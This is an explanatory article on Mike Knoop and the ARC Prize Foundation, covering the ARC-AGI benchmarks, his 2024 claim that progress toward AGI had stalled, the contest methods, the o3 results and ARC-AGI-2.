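# Mike Knoop and the ARC Prize Foundation on progress toward AGI

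## The claim of June 2024 that progress toward AGI had stalled

Mike Knoop is a software entrepreneur who co-founded Zapier, which lets people without programming skills connect thousands of online applications and automate work between them. His best-known work in AI is the ARC Prize, a public contest he set up with François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of the programming library Keras. Entrants try to solve ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Knoop and Chollet launched the contest on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million in prize money, claiming that progress toward AGI had stalled and that restarting it would take new ideas.

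Knoop ran product and engineering at Zapier until 2022. In January of that year, a paper on "chain of thought" showed that language models answer harder questions correctly when they first write out the intermediate steps. Knoop had thought he already knew what these models could do, and the result surprised him enough that he gave up his executive role to do hands-on AI research at Zapier. He wanted to know whether the field was on the path to AGI, he said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, recorded two weeks after the prize's launch. He tried ARC-AGI himself by running code from earlier contests with newer models, and scored about 20%, he told the podcaster Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*. Early in 2024 he flew out to meet Chollet, and he then put $1 million of his own money into the prize.

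The organisation behind the contest called itself a nonprofit from the start, but it was small, and Knoop and Chollet paid for it themselves. In January 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced that it would grow into "a proper non-profit foundation", with Greg Kamradt, who had helped run the 2024 contest, as president and the two founders on the board. McKay reported in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* that it would take American charitable tax status and start raising funds. That same month Knoop and Chollet announced Ndea, a research lab that pursues program synthesis, which means searching for a program that turns every example input into its output, then running that program on a new input. Knoop says AGI needs new ideas of this kind. He favoured program synthesis before Ndea existed, but since then he has had a professional stake in being right about it.

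### Chollet's definition and a worked puzzle

Whether progress had stalled depends on what one means by AGI. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little a system needs in order to master a task that is new to it. Without its weighting terms, his measure comes to roughly this:

> intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

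Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from anything it practiced. Suppose two programs each solve 80 of 100 puzzles, one after training on millions of similar puzzles and the other after seeing three examples of each. Their skill is equal, but the second is far more intelligent. Knoop and the foundation also take computation into account, because a program with unlimited computation could try every possible answer, and people don't work that way.

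Knoop contrasted this with the definition OpenAI popularized, that AGI is a system that can do most economically valuable work. He thought that was a fine goal, and told Sequoia's hosts that current designs might be "within spitting distance of it". So his claim that progress had stalled did not mean that AI had stopped becoming more useful. Someone who used the economic definition could accept every ARC score and still think progress was fast.

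An ARC-AGI task shows two or more pairs of small grids, each pair an input and its output. Every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule behind the pairs and apply it to a new input. Each task has its own rule and requires only the background knowledge children have by about age four: counting, symmetry, and what makes something an object. In the following made-up example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

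```
Example 1, input      Example 1, output
0 0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0             0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0             0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0             0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0 0

Example 2, input      Example 2, output
3 3 3 3 0 0           3 3 3 3 0 0
3 0 0 3 0 3           3 4 4 3 0 3
3 3 3 3 0 3           3 3 3 3 0 3
0 0 0 0 0 3           0 0 0 0 0 3

Test input            Answer
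3 3 3 0 3 3 3         3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 3         3 4 3 0 3 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 0 3         3 3 3 0 3 0 3
0 0 0 0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In the first example the middle cell turns yellow. Several rules could explain this: colouring the centre of the grid, colouring any black cell with green on its left and right, or colouring whatever green encloses. The second example rules out the first rule, because its yellow cells are to one side of the centre. It also rules out the second, because two black cells in the fifth column have green on their left and right but stay black. The third rule fits both examples, so a black cell turns yellow if green shuts it off from the edge of the grid. In the test input, the left-hand shape is a closed box, so its hole turns yellow. The right-hand shape is an arch, open at the bottom, so its inside stays black, and an answer with even one wrong cell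 fails the task.

People find the tasks easy. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024*, their technical report on the contest, that the first two people to try the 100 hidden tasks of the private set scored 97% and 98%. The contest's Grand Prize required 85%, which Knoop at first described as the low end of the human average. A reader pointed out that the figure came from an easier set of tasks, and ARC Prize (2024) corrected it a day after launch, conceding that the target was "somewhat arbitrary".

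### What Knoop claimed

The top of the ARC Prize site read "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed," above the names of both hosts. Knoop himself used nearly the same words in the abstract of his talk of 11 July 2024, in Arize's *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI*, which begins, "Progress toward AGI has stalled out. Many people don't know or believe this yet." On the prize's launch day, he and Chollet had also appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Knoop argued there that the longer ARC remained unsolved despite the new prize, the stronger the case "that we've stalled out in progress".

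The slogan bundles three claims, and they need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that models' generality had stopped improving. Knoop accepted that large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, generalise better than anything before them. But he dated that gain to the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and saw no gain since. Chollet and colleagues put the plateau between 2020 and early 2024, when models grew and memorised more but their generality stayed "roughly static".

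Another part of the claim was that language models and secrecy had crowded out everything else. Knoop pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini gave no technical detail, whereas the transformer came out of a chain of published work that passed between Google, a university lab and OpenAI. He also estimated on Cognitive Revolution that investors had put $20 billion into language-model startups in 2023 and perhaps a couple of hundred million into companies trying new architectures or learning algorithms. He called that 20 to 1, but his figures make it nearer 100 to 1. Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. There is good evidence that publication had largely stopped but weaker evidence that new ideas had, and Knoop himself told Sequoia Capital that he believed most of the big labs were working on new ideas internally.

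He therefore told Patel, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve," and he designed the contest to run every year. Winners would have to publish their code so that the next year's entrants could start from it. He thought the ideas needed to score about 50% were already known. He expected that going further would require a system that uses deep learning to guide a search through candidate programs, so that it tests a few likely rules, as a person does, rather than thousands.

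The claim rested on a comparison between ARC-AGI and other well-known tests. On tests such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), models had reached human level, and they did so faster with each new test. Knoop expected to find the same for ARC-AGI. Instead, the best score was 20% in 2020 and 33% in early 2024, and progress was slowing. The successive records in the technical report's chart are 20.6, 28.5, 31.4 and 34.3%.

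### What a flat score can show

A flat score on one benchmark does not by itself show that AI systems had stopped becoming more general. Official scores came only from the private set, in a contest that cut entries off from the internet. GPT-4 and Claude run on their makers' servers, so they could not enter. The scores that rose from 20% to 33% came from small programs, written mostly by outsiders, that ran for a few hours on one modest graphics processor. Those scores could have stayed level while the leading models improved a great deal.

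Knoop's best evidence was how the leading models scored when prompted directly. Chollet and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks, which anyone could download from GitHub, and that GPT-4o, released in May 2024 after four more years of scaling, scored 9%.

But a model's ability can improve while its score stays low, as Patel argued in the interview. He said that models often score near zero on a benchmark and then improve quickly, because a model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand tries to once in a hundred has improved tenfold without a visible change in its score. ARC's all-or-nothing marking would hide that kind of improvement. Chollet answered that it was an empirical question. Patel also cited Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary for it. Chollet assumed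 that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data. He may be right, but almost any success could be explained that way, which would leave ARC as the only evidence on whether progress had stalled.

Neglect is another explanation for the slow climb. When Knoop asked researchers around San Francisco, about nine in ten knew of Chollet, but only one or two in ten had heard of ARC. The 2020 contest offered just $20,000. Melanie Mitchell, who has long studied abstraction in people and machines, wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that most people in AI had barely paid attention to ARC. Chollet answered that big labs had tried it, got bad results and kept quiet, which is plausible but impossible to check. Four weeks after the larger prize appeared, the top private score was already 39%, which suggests that neglect had played a part.

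The puzzles were also a poor measure of progress toward AGI in the range of scores that mattered. No single entry in the 2020 contest solved much more than 20% of the private tasks, but together the entries solved 49% by brute force, combining hand-written grid operations until something fitted the examples. The whole rise from 20% to 33% was therefore within reach of a search that involved no learning. ARC Prize acknowledged in December 2024 that a large fraction of the tasks carried little "useful signal towards general intelligence". The set was also so small that the last step in the slowing series of records, from 31.4% to 34.3%, amounted to about three puzzles.

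Knoop and the foundation held that beating ARC-AGI is "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. If so, a low score proves that a system is not AGI. How much the score reveals about whether the system is closer to AGI than its predecessor depends on how well the puzzles track generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that they measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. With ARC-AGI-1 nearly saturated, *PotARCin* (2026) raises the same doubt about high scores, asking whether they reflect robust competence. The evidence of June 2024 does show that the best language models failed at something most people find easy, and that making them bigger had barely helped. Knoop went further in calling progress "static", and he relied mainly on an argument about how the models work.

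### Labenz's disagreement

Labenz examined that argument in a July 2024 Cognitive Revolution interview, the best test it got that summer. He had used language models intensively for three years and thought their progress in reasoning was incomplete but "unmistakable". But when he solved ARC puzzles himself, he seemed to grasp the rule by intuition before he could put it into words. He agreed that models were bad at this and that an AI scientist would need it.

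Labenz and Knoop differed most sharply over scale. Labenz pointed out that an ARC task has the form of a few-shot prompt, where the user gives a model several examples and the model continues the pattern, and that GPT-3 had become famous for doing this. Knoop replied that "learning" was probably the wrong word for it. He said a bigger model needs fewer examples because its training has already covered more tasks like the one in the prompt, and the examples only help it find the right one. Labenz responded by citing a 2022 paper. The paper describes what gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network, would look like if someone wrote it into a network's weights, and reports finding that pattern in models trained in the ordinary way. To Labenz, that looked like learning from the prompt.

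Knoop conceded that language models "clearly do" generalise, but said they do so no further than the first transformers did. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an early transformer, on small logic problems (if x then y, if y then z). It scored 100% on new problems generated in the same way. On problems generated by a different method, its accuracy fell as the chains of deduction grew longer, eventually below 50%. Yet the same network got everything right when the researchers set its weights by hand. A small model trained for one experiment is weak evidence about GPT-4. The result also points to a fault in the training method rather than the architecture, as Knoop himself remarked.

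Some of the disagreement was about what "intelligent" means. Labenz counts a system as intelligent if it succeeds at tasks for which nobody can write down an explicit procedure, however much training that took. By that standard, the progress was obvious. Knoop objected that this would let in brute-force search. Labenz said the distinction would hardly matter in practice if a system were fast and cheap enough to compete with people.

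Knoop and Labenz still disagreed about whether current architectures could win the Grand Prize, which a score could settle. Knoop suspected they would fall short and "maybe get 50 or 60%", even though Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had just reached 42% on the public leaderboard by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. Labenz said he would bet that scaling alone would be enough. He thought people could get there with a big enough budget, but that the contest's limits on computing power would make it hard. Five months later OpenAI's o3 passed 85% with such a budget.

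## The 2024 contest and OpenAI's o3

The first ARC Prize ran from 11 June to 10 November 2024, and nobody won its $600,000 Grand Prize. The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5%, well short of the 85% target. In all, 1,430 teams sent 17,789 entries to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Each entry had under 12 hours to work through the 100 hidden tasks on a single graphics processor.

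Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, scored 55.5%, up from 33% a year earlier. But MindsAI chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible to win, so first place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The next two entries scored 40%, and the two after that scored 37%. MindsAI described its approach the following June in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025).

A second leaderboard, without prizes, allowed commercial models such as GPT-4o. Its entrants could spend up to $10,000 on a run, about a thousand times the computing budget of a contest entry. Their official scores came from the semi-private set, another 100 hidden tasks. These tasks could leak because they passed through the servers of the companies that run the models. The top score was 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects'. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that beating ARC-AGI might not require massive computation.

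### Test-time training

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed after training. Test-time training adjusts them again for each puzzle by training the model on the puzzle's examples before it answers. Cole and his teammate Mohamed Osman were already doing this on ARC in 2023, and several of the best entries did it in 2024.

Two or three examples are too few to train on, so the first step is to make more. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) do this by hiding one example at a time. In the puzzle where holes enclosed by green turn yellow, the model would see the first pair of grids and train on producing the second output, then the reverse. The software also rotates and flips the grids and swaps their colours, since a rule about enclosed holes holds in any orientation.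 This turns a handful of examples into as many as 250 practice puzzles.

The software then trains the model for a small number of steps, adjusting only a small set of added weights, with a new set for each puzzle. The model predicts the answer for several rotated and flipped versions of the test input. The software returns these predictions to the original orientation and selects the three most frequent answers from each transformation. A final vote among those answers determines the two permitted attempts.

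This procedure raised the score of a model already trained on ARC-like puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public evaluation tasks. Starting from another team's model raised that to 53.0%, and adding the same team's program-writing model brought it to 61.9%. In trials with a smaller model, leaving out the rotations and other transformations reduced the number of solved tasks by 55%, and sharing one set of added weights across all puzzles reduced it by 24%. The second result suggests that part of the gain came from adapting to the individual puzzle, not just from more training on the format.

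The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set, 15 points below the public score of 62.8% listed on the leaderboard. The foundation considers a gap of more than ten points overfitting. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden tasks differ more from the training material than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks.

The ARChitects trained on each puzzle in much the same way, for 64 steps, but chose among candidate answers differently. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describe a search that builds up possible answer grids cell by cell and drops any whose probability, according to the model, falls below 9%. The software then shows the model each surviving candidate in 16 rotated, reflected and recoloured views and multiplies the probabilities:

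> score of a candidate = P(candidate in view 1) × P(candidate in view 2) × … × P(candidate in view 16)

Multiplying the probabilities penalises an answer that looks right in only one view. With two views, an answer with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01 scores 0.006, while one with 0.2 in both scores 0.04.

Their model solved 18.3% of the public evaluation tasks without these methods and 44.5% with test-time training. Generating answers from 16 views raised this to 62.5%, adding the product score raised it to 67.6%, and adding the search raised it to 71.6%, at about two cents per task. So about half the improvement came from using several views of each puzzle, which relies on people's knowledge that ARC's rules usually still hold after rotation. Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly language and logic tasks without such symmetries, where it helped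 much less, raising accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%.

### Searching for programs with GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write programs to solve the puzzles instead of writing the answer grids directly. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes six days of work that began when a colleague told him he could surely beat the record with a language model. He gave GPT-4o each puzzle as images and text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and sampled about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle. His software ran the programs on the example inputs and picked the 12 most promising. He then showed GPT-4o the outputs of those 12 and had it write about 3,000 revisions. He chose the answer by a vote among the programs that got every example right.

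This approach solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with three attempts at each, or 48% with the usual two. His official scores were 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. According to ARC Prize, the 43% run used 2,048 programs per task. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Revision helped far more than he expected, raising the score from 37% to 50%. Sampling alone would have needed about 100,000 programs to do the same. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% this way would take around 100 million programs per task and cost millions of dollars.

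Greenblatt thought his result was evidence against Chollet's view that language models learn nothing from a prompt. He argued that picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o must have used the examples to make guesses that were already close to the right rule. The foundation replied that brute-force search also improves with computation along a similar curve. But the brute-force entries relied on hand-written grid operations, whereas GPT-4o was writing ordinary Python. Greenblatt claimed only a weak kind of learning, and his argument supports that claim. The learning was weak enough that GPT-4o needed thousands of tries.

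Jeremy Berman built on Greenblatt's idea using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as he explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024). His score of 53.6% was the highest on the second leaderboard.

### Why the two methods solve different puzzles

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which won the contest's first paper prize, compared writing a program ("induction") with predicting the output grid directly ("transduction"). The researchers trained two copies of one language model on the same synthetic puzzles, one for each method. The program writer solved 18.8% of the public evaluation tasks and the grid predictor 15.3%, but each failed on most of the tasks the other solved. Together they solved 26.5%. When the researchers retrained the models from different random starts, each method kept solving the same tasks, so chance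 does not explain why the two methods solved different ones.

Programs did better on tasks that required exact computation or several operations in sequence, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier, perceptual rules that are awkward to code. Software can check a program against the examples, although about 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave a wrong answer. A directly predicted grid can't be checked this way, but the model always produces one. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used direct prediction when no program fitted the examples.

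Chollet and colleagues concluded that only entries combining program search with direct grid prediction could compete for the top score, and they listed the ARChitects among those entries. This does not match the winners' own account, in which a model writes grids directly, without program search. The two approaches also solve more of the same tasks as direct prediction improves. Li and colleagues' grid predictor solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program writer solved, and 73.5% of them with Akyürek's test-time training.

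### Admitted weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1

Besides the tasks that brute force could solve, the technical report acknowledges other flaws in the benchmark. Four contests since 2020 had used the same 100 private tasks. Over those years the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores back to entrants, and each score revealed a little about the hidden answers. The public, semi-private and private sets also probably differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to compare a private score with a semi-private one.

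Human performance is less clear-cut than the first two testers' scores of 97% and 98% suggest. Akyürek and colleagues cite a study of online workers in which the average person solved 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks, though nearly every task was solved by at least one worker. By that measure, the best open systems of 2024 had caught up with the average participant on those tasks.

### The o3 scores

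OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. ARC Prize had tested o3 in advance and presented the scores alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Chollet wrote ARC Prize's analysis, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

OpenAI asked for o3 to be tested at two compute settings. At the low setting, o3 worked through each task 6 times and scored 75.7% on the semi-private set. At the high setting, it worked through each task 1,024 times, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. At the prices the foundation now uses, the low setting cost about $26 per task and the high setting $4,560. The foundation had paid people about $5 per task.

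Those dollar figures are rough, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 and the foundation used the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported the original estimate of $6,677 for the low-compute run on the 400 public tasks. The foundation later raised its estimate for the same run to $66,772. At that rate, the semi-private run that took first place on the leaderboard would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit.

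OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. That was within the rules, since those tasks exist for training and the ARChitects used them too. But it makes o3 harder to compare with GPT-4o, which scored 5% on the semi-private set from a plain prompt. The foundation had not tested a version of o3 without that training.

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that more computation would not have got GPT-4 there, but that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, so he guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising. If so, o3 was doing program synthesis with programs written in English. By contrast, *(Voiceover) OpenAI's o3*, an episode from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, summed up the design as "still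 no tree search".

He also mentions in his post that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could by then score 81% on the private set, so ARC-AGI-1 was close to being beaten even without o3.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its semi-private scores as 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for an official score. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC, that it had tuned it for chat and products, and that users would get less computation than the December tests used. Any of these differences could account for the lower scores, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

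### From "has stalled" to "had stalled"

Knoop stopped describing AGI progress as stalled before o3 appeared. Announcing the contest's winners for ARC Prize in early December, he wrote that progress "had stalled" when the prize launched, but added, "We believe AGI progress is no longer stalled. But we still need new ideas." He credited the change to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, and o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had previewed in September. He called o1 the biggest leap in generalization in any commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019.

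The ARC scores did little to support Knoop's claim. The o1 preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, only four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. On the public set, both scored 21%. Knoop was judging o1 mainly by how he thought it worked, as he had judged earlier models.

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, that anyone could download. R1 had learned partly from reasoning that people had written or corrected. R1-Zero had learned only by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Knoop argued in his next long analysis, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), that R1-Zero mattered more. It scored nearly as well as R1, which suggested that human examples were unnecessary where a computer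 could check the answers. A laboratory might therefore keep improving such a model without waiting for people to write more examples.

The table combines the foundation's semi-private results for these models.

| System | Kind of model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | language model | 5% | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | language model | 14% | not listed |
| R1-Zero | reasoning model | 14% | $0.11 |
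| R1 | reasoning model | 15.8% | $0.06 |
| o1, low to high effort | reasoning model | 20.5% to 35% | $0.43 to $1.31 |
| o3 as tested in December 2024, low compute | reasoning model | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 as tested in December 2024, high compute | reasoning model | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 as released, low and medium effort | reasoning model | 41% and 53% | not listed |

Knoop compared the scores of R1 and R1-Zero with GPT-4o's 5%, which he called "the pinnacle of years of pure LLM scaling". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14% is the fairer comparison, and R1-Zero only matched it. Results from o3 and the higher o1 settings support his case much better. He described o3 as the first practical, general system that could adapt to problems it had not seen.

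He still wrote that the field was "innovation constrained" and that enlarging ordinary language models was not the path to AGI. But because R1 was open, he expected more teams to push its methods to their limits, and he thought this increased "the chance of reaching AGI quickly". He did not say how quickly. A week later he appeared on a podcast from the software company Weights & Biases. The published notes for the episode, *R1, OpenAI's o3, and the ARC-AGI Benchmark* (Biewald, 2025), list AGI timelines among the topics but give no date or range.

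### Did o3 prove Knoop right?

The scores support Knoop's view of what the older models lacked. Making models bigger had barely helped, but training them to reason helped much more. Even the released o3, without the direct ARC training or the enormous budget, reached 53%.

The events of 2024 don't support Knoop's claim that progress toward AGI has stalled. DeepMind published AlphaProof in July and OpenAI previewed o1 in September, much too soon for a contest launched in June to have inspired either. Chollet traced the idea behind o3 to a June 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, hinted at similar work. MindsAI's test-time training also dates from 2023. Knoop himself had suspected that the big laboratories had unpublished ideas. The research behind their next models was well under way in June 2024, although their released models may have seemed to be improving little.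 It would therefore also be wrong to say that progress was stalled at the time.

The prize deserves more credit for the openly published research. The ARChitects and Akyürek's team published working code, and researchers are still building on the technique. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) is a controlled study of it in two newer ARC systems.

"New ideas" is also loose enough that o3 could vindicate people who disagreed with Knoop. Greenblatt had written in June 2024, "Progress has not stalled," and predicted that scale would solve ARC-AGI, given suitable tools and prompting. He could fairly point out that o3 was still a language model, with more training and far more computation per question. He also thought the disagreement mattered outside the contest. Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and Greenblatt argued that anyone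 who opposed it because they thought language models would not scale needed to be right about that. In his December post, Knoop still called the governor's veto correct because, he said, AGI needed more innovation.

Knoop himself predicted, more specifically, that deep learning would have to guide a search through programs. Chollet guesses that o3 works this way, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Knoop's guess of 50 or 60% for existing architectures was about right under the contest's limits. He also expected ARC to remain unsolved for years, but o3, running on OpenAI's budget, proved him wrong within six months.

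## ARC-AGI-2, from its 2025 launch to the 2026 prize

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3 passed 85% on the first version. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) kept the coloured grids, the example pairs and the two attempts in *ARC-AGI-2*, but changed the puzzles. They cut every evaluation task that the brute-force programs of 2020 had solved and wrote new ones aimed at the weaknesses of reasoning models. In many of these, several rules interact, or a shape is a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer. A made-up harder version of the green-box puzzle might have a small key in one corner that gives a fill colour for each outline colour, plus an exception for boxes with a notch.

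The new benchmark has 1,000 training tasks and 360 evaluation tasks, according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page. The evaluation tasks are divided into public, semi-private and private sets of 120 each. The foundation evened out the difficulty of the three sets.

The foundation also began to treat cost as part of the result. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task but doesn't combine the two into a single number. Each contest entry gets a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The foundation predicted on its *ARC-AGI-2* page, under the words "Scale is Not Enough", that "log-linear scaling" would not beat the benchmark. In log-linear scaling, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of points.

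### Two figures for human performance

The foundation gives human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as both 60% and 100%. The average tester solved about 60% of the tasks, while the 100% is the score of a panel that gets credit for a task if at least two of its members solved it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, without training. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved, so the panel was bound to score 100%.

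Most people can fail a task that passes that filter. If ten people try it and each has a one-in-five chance of solving it, there is a 62% chance that at least two succeed. An AI system gets the same two attempts as a single tester, so 60% is the fairer comparison. The 85% needed for the Grand Prize is well above the average person's score.

### The launch scores

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a launch statement reprinted by Willison (2025) that ordinary language models scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits. In April the foundation tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released. At medium effort it scored 2.9%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 2.3%. The leaderboard later listed them at 3.0% and 2.4%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. At high effort the models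 timed out or gave no answer on most tasks.

The same o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The average person scored about 60% on each version, though in separate studies with different participants. The new puzzles were therefore far harder for o3 but barely harder for people. This was the best evidence in 2025 for Knoop's view that the field lacked ideas rather than computation. The foundation expressed the same view in May, when it headed its post *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) "New ideas still needed."

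The designers had studied how reasoning models fail and written tasks to target those failures, which partly explains the low launch scores. A score of 3% also can't show whether models need a new idea or another year of the same kind of training. By December the best commercial model scored 37.6%.

### The 2025 contest and the refinement loop

Nobody won the Grand Prize in 2025 either. From March to November, 1,455 teams competed, about as many as the year before. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, took first place with 24% on the private set. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on many synthetic puzzles, then used test-time training much as the ARChitects had in 2024. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%.

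Knoop reviewed the year for ARC Prize (2025) on 5 December. The main scores he reported were these:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq, an AI company, had left Google's model unchanged and built what Knoop calls a refinement loop around it. The loop repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and revises it. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to the model's score and multiplied the cost by 38.

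The green-box puzzle shows how such a loop works. Suppose the model first generates a rule that turns a black cell yellow if it has green on its left and right. When the software applies this rule to both examples, the first comes out right, but in the second, two cells in the fifth column that should stay black turn yellow. The software sends those two cells back to the model, which generates a new rule that colours only cells enclosed by green. That rule reproduces both examples, so the software applies it to the test input.

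Jeremy Berman ran a loop like this on rules written in English, keeping the better candidates and having the model revise them. Eric Pang's version wrote the rules in Python and saved useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. Berman's version scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Pang's scored 26.0%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

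Knoop called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop", but Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had already revised its programs after seeing their outputs in June 2024. Knoop also stretches the term to cover a reasoning model's chain of thought, in which the model often rechecks an answer. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while the more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000. The technical report counts test-time training as refinement too. This definition covers almost any system that improves an answer in steps, so it is hard to say what was new in 2025.

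The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first prize for papers, has a better claim to being a new idea. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built it with seven million parameters and no pretrained language model. It drafts an answer grid and then improves it in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao's CompressARC is smaller, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone, by looking for the shortest description of it. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

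### Knoop's two conditions for automation

Knoop concluded from these results that reasoning systems could reliably automate a field, with "no new science needed", if the underlying model had enough knowledge of the field and the task gave a signal that a computer could check. Competition mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and reasoning models had excelled at them that year. Meeting the conditions costs money, because someone has to collect the knowledge and build the checker. Knoop therefore expected steady new results over the next 12 to 24 months, as people worked out which problems were worth the expense.

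He found it strange that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge, because human reasoning, he said, does not. He gave no evidence for this contrast, and it is surely too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people can solve an ARC puzzle without having seen thousands of others.

Knoop also wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well within the realm of science fiction". A year later, according to Faisal's news report on the contest results, *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the ARC Prize team was citing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had produced with Claude. Mathematics meets both of Knoop's conditions, so his rule allowed for such a proof. It is hard to say whether the proof also counts against his science-fiction remark, because he never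 said how to tell a paradigm shift from the solution of a very hard problem.

### What the models already knew about ARC

Knoop's rule raises the question of how much the models had learned about ARC in training. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC's website uses for 3 and 6. Knoop concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

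He is almost certainly right, but that doesn't prove cheating, since the rules allow training on the public training tasks. Knoop said he could not tell whether the laboratories had done it "either incidentally or intentionally", or how much it had helped. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* is harsher and asserts that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's specific logic.

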